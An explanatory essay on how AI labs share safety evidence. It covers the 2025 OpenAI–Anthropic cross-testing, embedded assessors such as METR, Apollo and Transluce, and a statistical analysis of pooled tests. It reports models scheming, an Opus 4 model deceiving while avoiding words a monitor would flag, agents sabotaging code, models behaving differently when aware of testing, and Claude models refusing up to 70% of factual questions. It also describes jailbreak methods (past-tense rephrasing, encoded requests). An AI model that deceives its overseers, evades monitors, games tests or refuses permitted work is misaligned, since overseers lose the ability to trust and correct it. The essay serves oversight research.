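- Keeping secrets: OpenAI hid a password in a model's instructions and tried to extract it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores.
- Jailbreaks: OpenAI asked 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations. The Claude models were most vulnerable to questions rephrased in the past tense, such as how people used to promote racism. o3 usually resisted these, but sometimes answered requests written in a simple computer code.
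- Facts: without web search, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. o3 refused far less often. In a test about real people it gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but it also made up more.
- Scheming: OpenAI ran 13 scenarios 100 times each. o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, and there was almost no difference between the two companies overall.

### Similar scores, different weaknesses

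In another test, OpenAI told each model to act as a maths tutor who helps students without giving them the answer, then tried to talk it into giving the answer. Sonnet 4 and o3 both did very well, but they failed in different ways. Sonnet 4 was better than o3 at resisting claims of authority and appeals to pity, such as a story about a blind student, but was more likely to believe that the tutoring rules had changed in the middle of the conversation.

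Both models were good but had different weak points, which is roughly what supporters of method diversity hope for. But this was only one test, and nobody outside the labs can say which part of the training caused the difference. The weak points also overlapped a good deal. One calm message, from a supposed fellow tutor who wanted to evaluate the model's teaching, fooled six of the seven versions OpenAI tried.

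When o3 planned to lie in the scheming tests, it usually wrote this plainly in its chain of thought. Opus 4 often avoided words associated with lying, even while it deceived people. A lab that built its monitor by reading o3's reasoning might therefore miss a similar plan in Opus 4's, and would be unlikely to discover this by testing only its own models.

### What the labs learned from each other

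OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found in its models mostly matched its existing research priorities. The overlap is reassuring about OpenAI's own tests, but it also suggests the two labs were already looking for much the same things. OpenAI particularly valued Anthropic's more unusual tests, which covered whistleblowing, "bizarre behavior", and spirituality and gratitude, but it named no serious danger that only Anthropic had noticed.

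The most useful result for Anthropic was probably its models' high refusal rate, which OpenAI recommended investigating. On one set of factual questions, the Claude models and o3 had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers, so they differed mainly in how willing they were to guess. Anthropic could act on this without knowing anything about OpenAI's training.

OpenAI also learned that its automatic grader was unreliable. In one jailbreak test, a landlord who despised several groups asked how to turn them away without breaking the law. Sonnet 4 refused, and the grader passed it. Opus 4 told the landlord to judge everyone by the same lawful criteria, such as credit history, and the grader failed it. Such errors affected every model but were more common for Claude. After reading many of the answers, OpenAI's researchers concluded that the grader had caused most of the apparent gap between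 the Claude models and OpenAI's own reasoning models on this test. A lab that tests only its own models may never notice that its grader is biased toward their way of refusing.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to both companies. OpenAI's testers found some of the attacks by working with particular OpenAI models, then replayed the same messages to Claude, which may have had weaknesses that nobody looked for. OpenAI also developed most of the scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models. The company warned against sweeping conclusions because the tests were deliberately difficult and did not measure how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use.

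These models were already on the market, so the exercise also came too late to protect their first users. By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had launched GPT-5.

OpenAI published many of its test prompts and some of the models' reasoning, so readers learned a lot about its tests but almost nothing about how either lab trains its models. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run, but neither company appears to have published a second round by early December 2026. Soon after the exercise, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access in a dispute over terms of use, according to a longer version of *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. Both companies said the withdrawal was unrelated to the exercise.

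The closest thing to a follow-up from a lab may be a 2026 study by Lynch and colleagues, whose five authors include researchers from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. They tested frontier models as agents in high-stakes situations and found cases of models mislabelling data, coaching whistleblowers and sabotaging code. But this was one team's study, and OpenAI did not test Claude in return.

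### Assessors inside the labs

Labs can also let outside evaluators examine them, so that competitors don't have to inspect each other. One kind, an embedded assessor, has access inside a lab close to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts that the leaders of frontier companies promised such access in September 2026.

Apollo Research proposes that assessors try to confirm or refute a lab's specific safety claims and publish the results. For example, if Alder claimed that its monitor would catch a model tampering with its own training, an assessor could try to get some tampering past the monitor. Other labs would learn the result even if the assessor never described Alder's training.

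METR's work at Anthropic is the most advanced example. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. Anthropic has compared the assessors to the examiners that regulators place inside banks, and says it can't veto their reports.

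METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In a risk report published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

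METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but concludes that they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report could hardly have reached the second conclusion.

In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with too few people and badly framed questions. METR published this criticism and was still allowed back, so it has some real independence.

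### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's November report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed details were confidential and could help its competitors move faster.

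METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some of the redactions were hard even to describe without giving away what they concealed.

The missing evidence matters because the published figures can be explained in more than one way. METR found that scores on Anthropic's index of capability had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. When it included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that the company might tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. Readers can't see most of the best evidence for choosing between these explanations. METR found that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so other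 researchers might have read it differently.

This is a fairly clear example of a lab sharing a result but not its methods, since competitors know that Anthropic has sped up but not how. Such evidence is unusually hard to share, because showing what makes research faster could help a rival speed up too. A report that a model lies to its users would probably need fewer redactions.

Even then, the most useful detail may reveal the most about a lab's methods. Suppose an assessor finds that Alder's model began to lie more often after a particular change to its rewards. Birch would benefit most from hearing about that change, but the change is part of Alder's method. If Alder leaves it out, Birch learns only that something made the model lie more often and has to guess the cause.

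### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is an interpretability company.

Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists the questions they will investigate:

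- whether training gives models a reason to undermine the people or systems that control them;
- whether tests can provoke this behaviour;
- whether it happens when OpenAI's own staff use the models;
- whether anyone would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

Transluce has a shorter pilot of six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the assessors can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and read their full chains of thought. They can also read selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI must approve the assessors and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It covers the cost of computing but doesn't pay Transluce.

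Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask it to remove non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if these removals affected its conclusions, and it will list which requests for access OpenAI refused. Apollo Research has similar rights to explain the limits of its work, and calls this "meta-transparency". These rights make it harder for a lab to present a restricted inspection as a thorough one, though readers still can't see the missing evidence.

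The most serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. New kinds of failure will probably appear first in a lab's most capable models, which the lab may use internally well before releasing them. If Transluce discovered that one of OpenAI's had learned to deceive its monitors, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete report. But it couldn't publish a warning to the public or to other labs such as Anthropic and Google.

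Sam Altman had promised assessors the same access as an employee, but Transluce states that its access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but praises the choice of assessors and points out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do this. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

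### The same assessor at several labs

METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared models and information with METR for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report examined whether AI agents inside the four companies could have started running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR gave each company a private report, and each company approved what METR disclosed about it.

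An assessor in this position can spread knowledge without breaking any promise. Suppose METR notices that one lab's model conceals its mistakes when it works overnight without supervision. METR may not be able to tell the other lab, but its staff can run a similar test there. If the second lab's model does the same thing, that lab will learn about the problem without learning how its rival trains models, and it might well find a different remedy.

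The assessor could also miss the same problems at several labs. If METR's staff never think to test for some kind of deception, they will probably overlook it at every lab they visit. Reassuring METR reports on four companies would then amount to a single opinion.

OpenAI reduces this danger by using four assessors with different specialities. It says in its account of external testing that it has also let outside teams choose their own methods when testing models before release. But the assessors may not think fully independently of OpenAI. Apollo Research helped design the scheming tests that OpenAI ran on Claude in 2025, and has worked with OpenAI on testing OpenAI's training against scheming. That experience will help Apollo's staff understand OpenAI's work, but they may be slow to notice flaws in tests they helped write.

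Assessors can follow the same standard and still use different methods, for example to detect lies. METR contributed to one such standard, AEF-1, which concerns evaluators' independence, access and transparency (METR, 2025). Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

### Why pooling tests helps and replacing them hurts

When labs swap tests or hire the same assessor, several models face the same tests. Popov and Littlewood worked out how shared tests affect the chance that separately written programs fail together, and their reasoning also applies to AI models.

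Suppose Alder and Birch each have a product, and each product has a certain fault with probability 0.2, independently of the other. Each lab has written a set of tests that catches the fault half the time, and a lab that catches the fault repairs it completely. Before any testing, the probability that both products have the fault is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%.

If each lab uses its own set, each product keeps the fault with probability 0.1, and both keep it with probability

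0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

If both labs use the same set, it either catches the fault wherever it occurs or misses it in both products. The probability that both keep the fault is then

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.02,

which is twice as high, although each product is as reliable as before. If both labs use both sets, the fault survives only when both sets miss it, which happens a quarter of the time. The probability that both products keep it is

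0.2 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.01.

| | Each product has the fault | Both have it | At least one has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No testing | 20% | 4% | 36% |
| Each lab uses its own tests | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| Both labs use one common set | 10% | 2% | 18% |
| Both labs use both sets | 5% | 1% | 9% |

Pooling the tests halves each product's failure rate without making joint failure more likely. In this example, a set that misses the fault in one product also misses it in the other. If the fault looked different in the two products, so that missing it in one was independent of missing it in the other, pooling would also reduce joint failures to 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.

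Popov and Littlewood's general result explains why a single common set is worse. Let *ξ* be the probability that a product still fails in some situation after its developers have used a particular set of tests. Some sets are better than others, so *ξ* varies from set to set. For two products built by the same method and tested with one common set, the probability that both fail is

(average of *ξ*)² + variance of *ξ*.

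In the example, *ξ* is 0 when the set catches the fault and 0.2 when it doesn't. Its average is 0.1 and its variance is 0.01, so the squared average plus the variance is 0.02. With separate sets, the variance term disappears. The variance would also be zero if every set were equally good, but Popov and Littlewood consider that unrealistic.

If the products come from different methods, a covariance replaces the variance. Using a common set of tests could then reduce joint failures, if the tests that work best on one product tend to work worst on the other. Popov and Littlewood couldn't say how often this would happen in practice.

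OpenAI and Anthropic pooled tests on a small scale in the 2025 exercise, each adding the other's tests to its own. A standards body like the one they and Google are planning could also pool labs' tests, or it could lead labs to replace their own tests with a common set.

Popov and Littlewood point out that pooling tests makes most sense when they take a lot of work to write and little to run. If most of the work is in running them, it may be better to give each product a different set. Many alignment tests probably fit the first case, since a researcher may need months to invent a convincing scenario that a computer can then run hundreds of times. Tests in which an agent works for days could be an exception.

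### When labs train their models to pass

The example assumes that a lab which finds a fault really removes it. Suppose instead that half of all repairs only hide the fault from the tests, and that Alder and Birch use the same repair, so that it works for both or for neither. If they pool their tests, the fault survives with probability

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625.

Each product is then faulty 12.5% of the time, and both are faulty 2.5% of the time. If each lab had used only its own tests and repairs, each product would be faulty 15% of the time, but both only 2.25% of the time. Pooling now makes joint failure slightly more likely and leaves the labs with no unused tests that might expose the hidden fault.

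Training against tests is becoming easier. Chen and colleagues set AI agents to work on alignment, and the agents raised models' scores on several public safety benchmarks at once. Those gains mostly carried over to other tests, but a less careful lab could use such agents without checking whether its gains did too. Models can also make a test less reliable even when developers don't train against it. OpenAI says models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

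Pooling also fails if labs have the same wrong idea of what counts as a pass. Popov and Littlewood consider an extreme case called back-to-back testing, in which nobody knows the right answers and engineers compare the outputs of two programs. The engineers investigate when the outputs differ, because at least one program must be wrong, but they don't notice when both programs make the same mistake.

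In the example, comparing the two products would reveal the fault whenever only one of them had it. If the labs repaired all of those cases, each product's failure rate would fall from 20% to 4%. But the probability that both have the fault would still be 4%, as it was before testing. The two products would then agree every time, so anyone who relied on the comparison would think neither had any faults.

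Labs take a similar risk when they use one AI model to grade another, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. OpenAI's grader made a relatively harmless error when it failed Opus 4 for giving the landlord lawful advice. A grader that accepted every model's claim to have finished its work would be more dangerous, especially if every lab used it. OpenAI found its grader's errors by reading the answers, so labs that share tests should also share some of the answers for others to regrade.

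### Reports of failures and incidents

The simplest way for a lab to share evidence is to tell others what went wrong. Labs already do this to some extent, in papers and through the Frontier Model Forum. For example, Google described how a training penalty accidentally affected a model's written reasoning. Outsiders can also report problems. METR published a brief independent investigation of how AI agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in a hacking incident that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

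A short report of what happened and how often reveals very little about a lab's methods, but an explanation of the cause reveals more. From Google's account, for example, competitors could learn that Google penalises models for taking shortcuts, and roughly how one of its penalties had gone wrong.

A lab could report in stages. It could tell everyone what happened and under what conditions, but give the details of its training only to an assessor, who could confirm that the explanation made sense. The Frontier Model Forum has raised the concern that short deadlines for formal incident reports can force a company to explain an incident before it understands the cause. A quick first report that only described the incident would avoid this problem. The Forum also warns that a vague duty to share produces reports without context, which waste readers' time.

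A lab that reports a failed method should also say what it tried, for how long, and on what size of model, even though this reveals something about its research. Other labs can then judge whether the method failed or the first lab gave up too early.

The main weakness of voluntary reports is that labs choose which failures to reveal. A lab has little reason to publish a failure that would frighten its customers, unless it expects somebody else to find out. Embedded assessors could help by checking the published failures against what they have seen inside the lab.

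### Tests that the labs never see

An outside group can keep its tests private and publish only the results. Labs then can't easily train their models to pass them, and other labs learn almost nothing about a lab's methods from its results. The UK's AI Security Institute and several other organisations test models before release using their own methods, though they don't necessarily keep every question secret.

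A private safety test would need some problems that the lab being tested has not seen, and preferably funding from another source. Epoch AI built a difficult math benchmark called FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI, which received access to most of the problems and their solutions. After this became controversial, Epoch AI checked OpenAI's results with a set of problems that OpenAI had not seen.

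The questions can also leak while the test is running. A lab that hosts its own model can read every question in its records unless it agrees not to keep those records. If the model fails, the lab's researchers will want to know why. Saying only that the model was dishonest doesn't help the lab much, but showing the dishonest answers reveals the questions, so the testers can't reuse them. The testers could show a few examples and write new questions each time, which is more expensive.

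Even a perfectly secret test becomes less reliable if a lab can take it repeatedly. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a lab submits 20 unsafe versions and their results are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The testers should therefore limit the number of attempts, or at least publish it. They should also use more than one private test, because a secret test that every lab must pass can have the same blind spot as a public one, and fewer people can notice it.

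### Publishing methods later

A lab could publish its evidence immediately and hold back its method for a few months. Other labs would know about the problem and could look for their own solutions before seeing the first lab's. The experiments on problem solving and programming contests give this idea some support.

No frontier lab appears to have delayed publication in order to keep labs' methods different. Google DeepMind reportedly delays some papers by six months, but for competitive reasons. A delay also doesn't guarantee different methods, since two groups that happened to be working separately both arrived at inoculation prompting.

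OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published in September 2026, include time to fix a problem before anyone publishes it, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The delay is sensible for a jailbreak, which attackers could use the same day. It makes less sense for a warning about a common kind of training, which other labs need before the first lab has finished its repair.

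A delay also hides less than it seems to. If Alder reports that it has cut deception by 90%, Birch learns that a solution exists and will probably guess something about it from Alder's earlier papers and job advertisements. That may be enough for a capable competitor to develop a similar method, as it was for DeepSeek with reasoning models. Staff who change jobs may reveal the rest. A delay of several years would therefore be hard to maintain, and it would keep outside critics from finding flaws in a method already in use.

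Alder might also worry that someone else would publish first and get the credit. Alder could give a dated description of the method to an assessor, who would release it on an agreed day, or sooner if the problem became urgent. The assessor could test the method in the meantime.

### Paying for unlike approaches

As Wu and O'Connor propose, funders can increase the variety of approaches without restricting what anyone shares. They can even require the groups they support to publish everything, which makes the methods public from the start.

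Several organisations, including Google DeepMind and the Frontier Model Forum's members (through the AI Safety Fund), already fund outside safety research, though method diversity isn't usually their main aim. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project, which invited proposals from fields as different as economics and complexity theory. Its initial funding of about £15 million is small compared with what a frontier lab spends on training.

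A funder that wanted different approaches would have to compare proposals with each other as well as judge each on its merits, and might have to reject an excellent one because it resembled three others. Dung and Mai's table of failure modes is a rough guide to such choices. If the same few experts review every proposal, the funder may still end up with projects that share an assumption.

Some information also leaks before publication, because reviewers read competing proposals and may work for a lab or advise one. A funder can ask reviewers to declare these ties, but in a small field it may struggle to find enough experts who have no ties to a lab.

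The bigger difficulty is that a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and university groups can rarely afford to test it at that scale. AI labs have the computers but little reason to use them to test a method that would make their products slower. A public funder could pay for the experiment and publish the result, so that every lab would know how well the method worked and how much it slowed the model before deciding whether to use it.
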